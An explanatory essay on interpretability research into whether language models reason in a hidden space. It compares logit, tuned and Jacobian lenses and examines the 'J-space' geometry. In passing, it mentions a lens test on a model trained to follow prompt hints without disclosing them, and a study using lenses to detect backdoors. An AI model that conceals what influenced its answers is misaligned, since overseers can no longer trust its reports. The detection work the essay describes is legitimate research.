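# Do language models reason in a hidden space that is not made of words?

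## What is being claimed, and what would count as a separate space

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Between reading a prompt and choosing the next word, it computes a long series of internal vectors that the user doesn't see. Interpretability is the study of what those vectors represent and how the model uses them. In July 2026, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started a public argument about one of the field's questions, whether a model reasons in an internal space of its own, apart from words.

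People who argue about whether language models reason in a hidden space often mean different things by "space" and by "words", so this section first explains how a model works. One prompt from the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) is enough to illustrate all of it: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8".

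### From the prompt to the answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The spider prompt comes to about eleven of them. The model turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and from then on keeps one running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers (Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34), and every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

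$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{update}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$. Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones. This is how information about "webs" can reach the position of "is". The rest comes from a block that processes each position separately.

One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields a prediction of the next token. To get that prediction the model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

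$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

Each score, or logit, measures how well the final vector matches one token's row. At the last position of the spider prompt, the row for "8" has the highest score.

So the vector at "is" starts out encoding little more than the word "is", and by the last layer it encodes "8". A natural guess is that, in between, the model works out which animal spins webs and then recalls how many legs it has. "Spider" would then be an unspoken intermediate, a concept that the answer depends on but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. This is only a guess at this point, because a model that had memorised a link between webs and eight would give the same answer.

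### What it means for a vector to contain "spider"

A concept such as "spider" is usually spread over many of the numbers in the vector, and each number takes part in many concepts. In many experiments, researchers find that a concept behaves like a direction, in that adding a multiple of the right vector to the stream strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. On this view, the value of the stream at one layer and position, called an activation, is a sum of such directions. At some middle layer of the spider prompt, the activation might contain a large amount of "spider", some "legs", and a lot of information about grammar and position.

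There seem to be more of these directions than the stream has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A flat sheet of paper shows how this could work. Only two directions on the sheet can be at right angles to each other, but three arrows set 120 degrees apart can represent three concepts if only one is active at a time. A unit step along one arrow scores 1 against that arrow and −0.5 against each of the others, which identifies the active concept. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions that barely overlap, and several can be active together before they start to interfere.

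Superposition matters to the dispute because it means that concepts need not occupy separate parts of the vector. "Spider" and grammatical information can be spread across the same numbers, so there may be no better way to say where "spider" is in the vector than to give its direction.

Researchers find such directions in two ways. One is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries. These entries, called SAE features, are learned without using the model's vocabulary, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and decide what to call it. The other is to use a vocabulary lens, which converts an activation into scores over tokens, so every direction it uses is already labeled with a word.

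Gurnee and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens, a vocabulary lens. For each token, at each layer, it gives the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Their "J-space" is the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions (at most about 25) in nonnegative amounts. On the spider prompt, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

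### How the argument started

Anthropic released the paper on 6 July 2026 with a post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*. The post contrasts the J-space with a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while reasoning. Anthropic wrote that the J-space allows the model "to think about a concept without writing it down". On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* described an internal workspace that Claude uses to hold and manipulate ideas "without putting them into words". Axios also reported, citing a company video, that Claude plans in "a separate area".

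The two phrasings differ slightly in meaning. "Without writing it down" is about the output. "Without putting them into words" can mean the same thing, or it can mean that the ideas have no words in them. A reader who combines that second meaning with the "separate area" will picture a hidden, non-linguistic space. The example in the same Axios article doesn't fit that reading well. Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied out an unrelated sentence, and "bridge" and "California" turned up in the J-space.

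Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as "organized principally around verbalizable representations", each tied to a token, and Anthropic's post describes it as "built almost entirely out of words". This is nearly the opposite of the popular claim that models reason in a hidden space not made of words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that because a language model can act only by producing tokens, an internal format that already lines up with the vocabulary reduces the need for translation. If that is right, they add, a model that also generates images could develop a visual part to its workspace. They acknowledge that their account may be incomplete and that the workspace may extend beyond what the lens can find.

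The term "workspace", which sounds like a place, comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which information becomes widely usable once it enters a small channel that many brain processes can access. The paper also drew its framing and many of its experiments from the theory.

Readers disagreed about whether the result shows that models think in words. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his roundup *No Space Like J-Space*, saw it as an illustration that models "think in tokens", so the choice of tokens affects which thoughts can be compact. He also quoted a commentator called antra, who argued that the lens can surface only content that could enter the text as words. A representation that slightly changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens, as a writing style might, would never rank high in it. A commenter on the copy of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong, *a global workspace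 in language models*, asked whether the technique would have found non-verbal thoughts if there were any, or whether it found words because it looked only for words.

The word "space" also seems to have confused some people. A LessWrong commenter who had met several of them that morning pointed out that the J-space is not a vector space of any kind. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says it isn't "a hidden room somewhere inside the network" either. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory and are enthusiastic about the paper, call the J-space "not even a linear subspace" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They describe it as a set of directions, each indexed by a token, in the same units that carry everything else.

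One exchange on LessWrong shows how easily people talk past each other on this question. A commentator who appears from the context to be Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, had written one of the commentaries Anthropic invited on the paper. He credited the paper with establishing a "cognitive space" in which a model stores intermediate variables during a forward pass. A critic answered that this was not a space unless one counted the whole residual stream, which everybody already knew about. The commentator replied that the notable finding was that the model represents concepts that belong to neither the input nor the output. Both can be right, because the commentator was claiming that the intermediate steps exist, and the critic was denying that they have a place of their own.

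### Three claims in one phrase

"Hidden non-linguistic space" makes a separate claim with each of its words.

"Hidden" means that the model takes reasoning steps it does not write. In the spider prompt, a middle layer would have to contain a trace of "spider", and later layers would have to use that trace to arrive at 8. A trace that no later layer uses is an association rather than a reasoning step.

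"Non-linguistic" means that the steps do not have a word-like format. A step counts as word-like if it runs along a direction associated with some vocabulary token, which doesn't require the model to form silent English sentences. As Gurnee and colleagues concede, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how the model binds them together. Some concepts also have no single token. "Prompt injection", a term for hostile instructions planted in a text, shows up in their lens as two separate tokens that a human has to put together. So the units could be words even if the model combines them in a way that looks nothing like language. Calling that way of combining them "non-linguistic" is a different claim from denying that the units are words.

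Calling it a "space" implies that the reasoning steps occupy a part of the activations distinct from the rest and from the directions that the unembedding reads. This claim can be held to a strict or a looser standard. The strict standard requires a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the stream, as a sheet of paper has fewer dimensions than the room it lies in, with the reasoning steps inside it and other content outside. The looser standard requires only a recognisable family of directions within the shared stream that the network's weights handle differently from the rest. Showing that the steps make up a small share of the activity is not enough to meet either standard. Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance, but *J-Space* points out that this is not the same as occupying 10% of the dimensions.

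Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, the model might represent the animal along the direction for the token "spider", mixed in with all the bookkeeping, and get 8 from it. That step is unwritten, but it is in a word-like format and not in a separate space.

Or let the model write "That is a spider, and spiders have eight legs" before it answers. Now the reasoning is all on the page. The activity that led from "webs" to "spider" may still match no word, though, and it may be smeared across the whole stream, in which case only the wordless-format claim is true. Something of this kind may happen when a model keeps track of line length. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage with fixed-width lines, and it broke the lines at about the right column while no number appeared in the lens readout at all. (When they asked for the length of a line, numbers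 did appear.)

A space can be separate without being hidden or containing anything other than words. For example, a model could reserve a block of coordinates as a draft buffer, store upcoming words there in a code used only there, and then output every one of them.

### The objection, and what would decide between the claims

The J-space is built from one direction for each token in the model's output vocabulary, so it cannot be a space apart from words. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so these directions may together span the entire stream. If they do, the J-space is not a separate part of the stream either.

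Commenters on LessWrong make the second half of this objection in almost the same terms. One wrote that the J-space, taken as a linear space, "is just the residual stream". Erik Hoel argues for the first half differently in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He objects that the method works backwards from what a model could report, so it is bound to find reportable things. That is a fair reason to distrust what the lens shows about format. It is a weaker reason to doubt that unwritten steps exist, because the method does not guarantee that a direction it finds will carry an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

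The three claims lead to different expectations about experiments:

| Claim | Readouts | Interventions | Geometry and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten steps | "Spider" is detectable before the answer forms, though no text contains it | Changing "spider" to another animal changes the number of legs | No prediction |
| Wordless format | Vocabulary lenses miss the step; other methods, such as SAE features, find it | Edits along word directions leave the answer alone; edits along other directions change it | The directions that carry steps lie far from the word directions |
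| Separate place | The steps are readable from one part of the activation and not from the remainder | Edits inside that part redirect the reasoning; equal edits outside it do not | That part has fewer dimensions than the stream, or the weights treat it differently; it stands apart from the unembedding's rows |

On its own, a blank readout from a vocabulary lens is weak evidence that a step is wordless, because a poor lens can also produce a blank. This is why the evidence in the wordless-format row must include finding the step with another method.

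Interventions provide stronger evidence on some of these claims. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence for an unwritten step. It also counts against a wordless format, at least for this step, because each direction belongs to a token. The result doesn't help determine whether there is a separate place for reasoning, because an edit along two directions could work just as well in a stream where everything is mixed together.

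## Reading intermediate activations as words

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" using a direction for each word, which they got from the Jacobian lens, the latest of several vocabulary lenses. These lenses all end by multiplying a vector by the unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the activation before that step. On a prompt like the spider one, that difference determines whether the top word is "spider", "eight" or gibberish.

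### The logit lens

The simplest vocabulary lens does almost nothing beforehand. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens. It takes the activation at layer $\ell$ and treats it as though it were the final one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The idea is less strange than it looks, because every layer adds to the stream. The final vector is the current one plus all the updates still to come,

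$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} \text{update}_k$$

and the logit lens leaves out the sum. In the last few layers, not much is missing. Further back, the method works only if the model already stores "spider" along the direction that the unembedding will eventually read as "spider", and a middle layer has no obvious need to do that.

In one example, *J-Space* applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens gives "been", "not" and "a", which could reasonably follow "has" but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

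### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to repair this in 2023. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares lenses as tools for detecting backdoors, they found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Their tuned lens learns a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

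$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout matches the model's final distribution over next tokens. This objective is sensible for predicting the model's answer early, but poor for finding "spider", because the model's answer will be "8" and training penalises a lens that ranks "spider" first.

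### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is instead based on how the model's later output would change if the activation changed slightly. A small change to one number in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones, since attention carries information forward. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final vector moves per unit of change in each number of the activation. If the stream has 4,000 dimensions, this is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix.

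Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices for a thousand sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and average them over prompts, over positions $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \geq t}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

This leaves one matrix per layer. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they measure the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.) To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the usual final steps:

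$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, this is exactly the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts captures the model's general tendency to say a word when a given direction is active. On the spider prompt alone, strengthening "spider" should make "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt would translate "spider" as "8", which reflects only how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8" by 3 in one context out of a thousand, and raises the score of "spider" itself by 0.1 in one context out of five. The average increases are 0.003 for "8" and 0.02 for "spider", so the averaged Jacobian would translate the direction as "spider".

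On the same Gemma prompt, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears in the J-lens readout from layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the readout shifts to words for body parts, including "legs" and "claws". The animal therefore appears about five layers earlier with the J-lens than with the logit lens.

The lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation, as though the activation were a small step away from zero. This is hard to justify in theory, because a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes. Nothing guarantees that the results will be sensible, so the lens has to be justified by how well its readouts perform.

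### Derivatives and regressions

Both $A_\ell$ and $J_\ell$ are linear stand-ins for the remaining layers, so it may seem odd that they read the same activation so differently. Part of the reason is that other positions also affect the output. In a simplified case, the final vector $y$ depends on the activations at two positions:

$$y = A h_t + B h_s$$

The derivative with respect to $h_t$ is $A$, since a derivative holds $h_s$ fixed. A least-squares regression of $y$ on $h_t$ alone gives a different slope:

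$$A + B \, \text{Cov}(h_s, h_t) \, \text{Cov}(h_t)^{-1}$$

The extra term attributes to $h_t$ the effects of whatever usually accompanies it elsewhere in the text. The term belongs in a regression because it improves the prediction, but it also means that the readout can contain material that this activation did not cause.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicate the contrast. They show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope exactly. This follows from an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein:

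$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h) \, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Yan and colleagues' proof does not establish that the J-lens is just a regression, because it treats the final vectors as a function of one position's activation and so omits the cross-position term above. Real activations also aren't Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting gap. Still, their result suggests that the choice of target matters as well as the choice between derivative and regression. They relate the J-lens to an average of present and future final vectors, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on the next token only. A regression onto that average would be a fairer comparison, and it might behave much more like the J-lens than the tuned lens does.

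Yan and colleagues also measured the errors layer by layer on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from non-Gaussian activations are both smaller in layers closer to the output. This is one explanation for why J-lens readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a model.

### Intermediate steps in the readouts

The clearest example of a multi-step readout comes from arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The obvious way to solve this is to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7. At the final position, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the J-lens readout in that order. All three are missing through about the first third of the network, then rise together until about 71% of the way through, where 21 reaches first place.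 The number 42 does so at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers.

The order in which the numbers appear is better evidence than the numbers alone, because a lens that only surfaced numbers related to the prompt could easily have shown 21 and 42 together or in the wrong order. However, this is one worked example, and the ranks of the three numbers rise together before they separate, so the numbers don't simply appear one after another.

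In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout goes from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven". In the final layers it switches to "edly", the text Claude is about to write. Over many similar trials, the target almost never appeared in the readout without an instruction to think about it, so the copied sentence is unlikely to produce "nine" by itself.

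A third prompt contains the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. The intermediate layers show words for what the protein does, even though the model's next output is another letter of the sequence. The logit lens gives mostly noise before the last few layers, and the tuned lens gives the next letter.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues also scored all three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt has an intermediate concept, known in advance, that is neither in the input nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step factual questions, short passages that evoke an unnamed concept, questions in other languages, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. In a couplet, for example, the concept is the rhyme word the model has not yet written.

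For each prompt they read one position and checked whether the intermediate was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. Pass@$k$ is the fraction of intermediates found this way. They then plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, so that a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1.

| Prompt set | J-lens against logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | J-lens ahead by a modest margin | Behind both |
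| Association | J-lens ahead by a modest margin | Recovers almost nothing |
| Other languages | J-lens well ahead | Behind both |
| Order of operations | J-lens well ahead | Behind both |
| Poetry | J-lens well ahead | Recovers almost nothing |
| Misspellings | J-lens well ahead | Behind both |

The scoring probably understates how much the J-lens adds in the middle layers. A hit at any layer counts, so the logit lens gets full credit when an intermediate is still present in the late layers, where the logit lens works well. But Gurnee and colleagues designed the test for their own method and chose only intermediates with a single-token name. A word can also appear on the list because it is associated with the prompt, even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

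The J-lens paper describes the logit lens as very useful in practice and as capturing much of the same content as the J-lens in the layers where it works. On one prompt where the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is red, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

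On that prompt, the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. It predicts early what kind of token the answer will be, and then ranks the most likely token of that kind first at every layer. "Mars" appears further down its list in some layers. The two sets where it recovers almost nothing fit this explanation, because the reading position there is a period or a line break, and the next token carries little information about the concept.

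Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant $b_\ell$ alone. This constant is the same for every prompt, so the improvement in those layers does not come from the activation being read.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged on predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. A lens can therefore predict the output well but be bad at showing how the model arrives at it. This matters for the attempts to reproduce the method, because some of them measured next-token prediction.

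### Attempts to reproduce it

Neel Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had an early copy of the paper and built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 prompts and still reproduced several of the paper's experiments. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, so the small sample is less of a weakness than it sounds.

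They also found that after a line such as "the drummer boy marched in line,", where the line break suggests a poem or song, the readout contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Words such as "song" or "poem" soon followed. The same Chinese tokens appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous text, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. Nanda describes this finding as preliminary.

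*JLence*, an informal reproduction, covers four smaller models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its prompts asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. On Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reaches the top of the J-lens readout at layer 25 of 42, six layers earlier than with the logit lens. The intermediate step is "France", which appears just beside "Paris" in the J-lens readout from layer 25 to layer 40. The earlier appearance of "Paris" isn't evidence of an intermediate step, because "Paris" is the answer.

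*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own next token. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens was ahead at layer 19, matching 10.7% of the time compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. That result differs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens predicts the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the models or from the measurements.

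The most negative result is *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which a self-described beginner tested two small models that OpenAI released in 2019. The J-lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. This alone is little evidence against the J-lens, since Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness in Claude. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens two to five places ahead, which is stronger evidence because it is designed to average over future positions. But the experiment did not test whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediates, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

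In that post, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers after the tester deleted all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$. But the winning readouts consisted of commas, spaces and other filler, and only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often correct guesses, so a lens can score well without reading anything from the activations.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a smaller advantage for the J-lens when it used both lenses to look for words that the open model Minerva-7B suppressed. The J-lens found a few more of these words at every depth, with 14 against 12 in the first third of the network and 25 against 21 in the band from 61% to 94% of the depth. In the early layers, each lens found some words that the other missed, so the difference there looks more like noise than a real advantage.

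Together, these tests make it likely that the J-lens recovers intermediates in models other than Claude. Its advantage over the logit lens is less certain and may depend on model size.

### False alarms and blanks

A reader of lens output can be misled by a meaningless word or by the absence of a word. There is little evidence on false alarms. In a comment on Nanda's review of the paper, one tester described an informal experiment with a publicly released lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The test model had learned to follow hints in its prompts without mentioning them, and the tester knew which responses involved a hint. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior on new data, while a simple method based on word counts in the visible text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

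On control inputs with no hidden behavior, the lens scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The tester counted this as chance. But if chance on this measure is 0.5, as is usual, the whole interval lies above it, and the lens may have been picking up a spurious signal. For this task at least, nobody has shown that reading the activations works better than reading the transcript.

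A lens can miss a concept that the model is representing, so a blank readout is weak evidence that a thought is absent. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant of the J-lens that computes the Jacobian differently. It blocks some gradients in the backward pass, the calculation that works back from the output to the activation, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested.

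"Japan" at layer 2 may be no more than an association with sushi. Even so, the J-lens missed something that was present and readable, so a blank in its early layers is weak evidence that nothing is there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also relies on a blank, but checks it against a comparable case. The paper examines a version of Qwen that acts as if a false statement in its prompt were true. The J-lens did not bring up words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" while this version generated text. It did bring them up in the original model, which shows that it can detect disbelief in a similar setting. The blank would mean very little without this comparison, and even with it, the result covers only disbelief that takes the form of those words in the middle layers.

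### What a list of words can establish

Readouts are good evidence that models represent steps they don't write, because nothing about how the lens is built would make 21 appear before 42, or make "nine" appear only when someone has asked for the sum. But readouts can't show that later layers use those steps, which must also be true for the steps to count as unwritten reasoning.

Vocabulary-lens results are much weaker evidence about format. The lens turns any vector, including random noise, into a ranked list of words, because its last step scores every token and nothing else. It would therefore output words whatever format the model used.

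The J-lens can also translate into words information that the model stores in another form. Suppose a model's middle layers stored numbers as points around a circle, in a code with no resemblance to its vocabulary, and later layers converted this code into number tokens. The Jacobian measures the effect of those later layers. If the conversion were regular enough, the lens would decode the number and print "21", just as it would if the model had stored the word.

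A word can also rank first while accounting for only a small part of the activation. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score depends on how far the activation points along that token's direction. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.016$. Even the best match among 100,000 random directions reaches only about 0.07. An activation with a cosine of 0.2 to the "spider" direction would therefore easily rank "spider" first, though that direction accounts for only $0.2^2$, or 4%, of the activation's squared length. Real token directions are not random and differ in length, so the actual threshold will be different. The remaining 96% could hold almost anything, including the representation of "spider" that the model actually uses in its computation.

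The list also depends on the tokenizer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that all three lenses work mainly with single tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has one token for "what does it mean", so a lens on Qwen can show it. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing but have no single token for it. If he is right, two models could be in the same state while processing an ambiguous line of verse, but the lens would show a phrase for one and scattered fragments, or nothing relevant, for the other.

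## Can directions taken from the vocabulary define a separate space?

Because the J-lens depends so heavily on its tokenizer, it seems poorly suited to finding a space separate from words. Critics of the "separate space" reading also argue that the J-lens could not yield such a space at all. Their argument rests on a few facts about matrices that Gurnee and colleagues also accept.

### Why the word directions fill the stream

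Apart from the rescaling step, the J-lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding $W_U$. Multiplying the two matrices together first gives the same scores, and each row of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. If $u_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$, written as a column, its J-lens vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

The "spider" direction at a middle layer is the output row for "spider", mapped back to that layer by the average Jacobian. The formula does not draw on any study of how the model stores facts about spiders.

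Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream, so every possible activation can be written as a weighted sum of them. If the stream has 4,000 dimensions and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, any 4,000 linearly independent J-lens vectors are enough. Even activations that represent grammar, line length or writing style can then be written in terms of word directions. The J-lens vectors act like a new set of axes for the same stream.

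The expression also isn't unique. There are 96,000 more vectors than the stream has dimensions, so a great many different sets of weights produce any given activation. Without a rule for choosing among them, the claim that an activation contains some "spider" has no definite meaning.

The construction also guarantees that every readout is a list of words, but not that a few words will score well above the rest. Gurnee and colleagues measured how sharply the scores peak and found almost no peaks in the first third of Claude's layers and clearly sharper peaks after that.

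The strongest version of the objection is that the J-lens vectors don't define a space separate from words, because the coordinates they supply are words, or one separate from the rest of the stream, because they supply no boundary.

Directions that come from the vocabulary don't have to fill the stream. If $J_\ell$ had rank 50, all 100,000 vectors would lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, which would meet the strict standard for a separate place even though every vector came from a token. Something close to this happens in Claude's early layers, where a small fraction of the dimensions captures most of the variation among the J-lens vectors, but the readouts in those layers are noisy. Coherent readouts begin about 38% of the way through the model, and there the vectors spread across most of the stream.

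### A limit on the number of words

The reply to the objection is that the J-space is not everything the vectors span. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, and only in nonnegative amounts:

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; a_i \geq 0 \Big\}$$

Here $S$ is a set of $k$ tokens. For each $S$, the allowed sums form a cone, a wedge with its tip at zero. The J-space is the union of these cones over all possible $S$. The J-space component of an activation is the point in this union closest to the activation, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

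With 100,000 tokens and $k = 25$, there are around $10^{100}$ choices, too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use gradient pursuit, an approximate method that builds the combination step by step.

A union of cones differs from a subspace. The sum of two members of a subspace is always another member, but the sum of two 25-word activations may need 50 words, which puts it outside the J-space. Reversing a member usually takes it outside as well. Each cone has only 25 of the stream's 4,000 dimensions, so even a huge number of cones has no volume, just as no finite number of lines can cover a sheet of paper. The J-space is therefore a proper subset of the stream, and the claim that it is "just the residual stream" is wrong.

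However, a real activation will almost never lie exactly in a set with no volume, so in practice its distance from the set matters instead. That distance depends on $k$, which Gurnee and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". They use 16 vectors to split up a concept and 25 to split up a probe for an unspoken intermediate.

The limit of about 25 vectors is based on a measurement. At each position, the researchers added J-lens vectors to the approximation until the next one improved it by less than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, the middle band with coherent readouts, the median stopping point was around 25 vectors, though the number varied with the context. In the first third of the model, they reached the stopping point almost immediately.

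*J-CoT* (2026), which proposes chains of thought that run in the J-space, lets the number of active words vary from one activation to the next. Instead of fixing that number, it penalizes the total size of the coefficients. This favors short descriptions but doesn't define a fixed boundary for a space.

### Three word directions in a plane

A stream with only two dimensions makes the dependence on $k$ easy to check. Give it three tokens, "legs", "spider" and "red", with vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

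$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.866), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.866)$$

These are overcomplete, since two of them would already span the plane. Now take the activation $(0, 1)$, which points straight up.

With $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays. The ray nearest to $(0, 1)$ is the "spider" ray, 30 degrees away, and the closest point on it is $0.866\, v_2$. This component has $0.866^2$, or 75%, of the activation's squared length. The remaining 25% counts as outside the J-space.

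With $k = 2$, each pair of neighbouring rays encloses a 120-degree wedge, and the three wedges together cover the plane. Now nothing lies outside:

$$(0, 1) = 0.577\, v_1 + 1.155\, v_2$$

For the same activation and token vectors, a quarter of the activation counts as "non-verbal" at one setting and none of it does at the other.

The example also shows why the rule against negative amounts is useful. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients doesn't change the activation. Subtracting 0.577 from each gives a second description of the same activation, $0.577\, v_2 - 0.577\, v_3$. A reader would read the first description as "spider and some legs" and the second as "spider minus red". Both stay within the two-word limit, but the ban on negative amounts rules out the second.

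The size of the vocabulary matters as well as $k$. With three rays, the worst-placed activation is 60 degrees from the nearest one and keeps only 25% of its squared length at $k = 1$. Adding three tokens midway between them puts every activation within 30 degrees of a ray and raises the worst case to 75%. This matters for real models because Gurnee and colleagues want to add vectors for words and phrases that take several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", which they point out makes the J-space strictly larger. If the added vectors pointed in every direction, even $k = 1$ would exclude almost nothing.

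### Cones and spans

In the appendix that formalises the J-space, the text and the equations disagree. Gurnee and colleagues describe a union of cones formed by nonnegative combinations, as they do in the main text. But the equation beside that description is a union of linear spans:

$$\mathcal{F} = \bigcup_{|S| = k} \text{span}\{v_i : i \in S\}$$

A span allows negative coefficients, so the span of the single vector $v_1$ is the whole line through it, while its cone is only the half of that line that points the same way as $v_1$. The appendix measures an activation's distance from the J-space by projecting the activation perpendicularly onto a span, which can give negative coefficients.

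In the plane example, the activation $(-1, 0)$ points directly away from "legs". With spans and $k = 1$, it lies on the "legs" line, so all of it counts as J-space. With cones, its nearest rays are "spider" and "red", each 60 degrees away, so only 25% of it counts.

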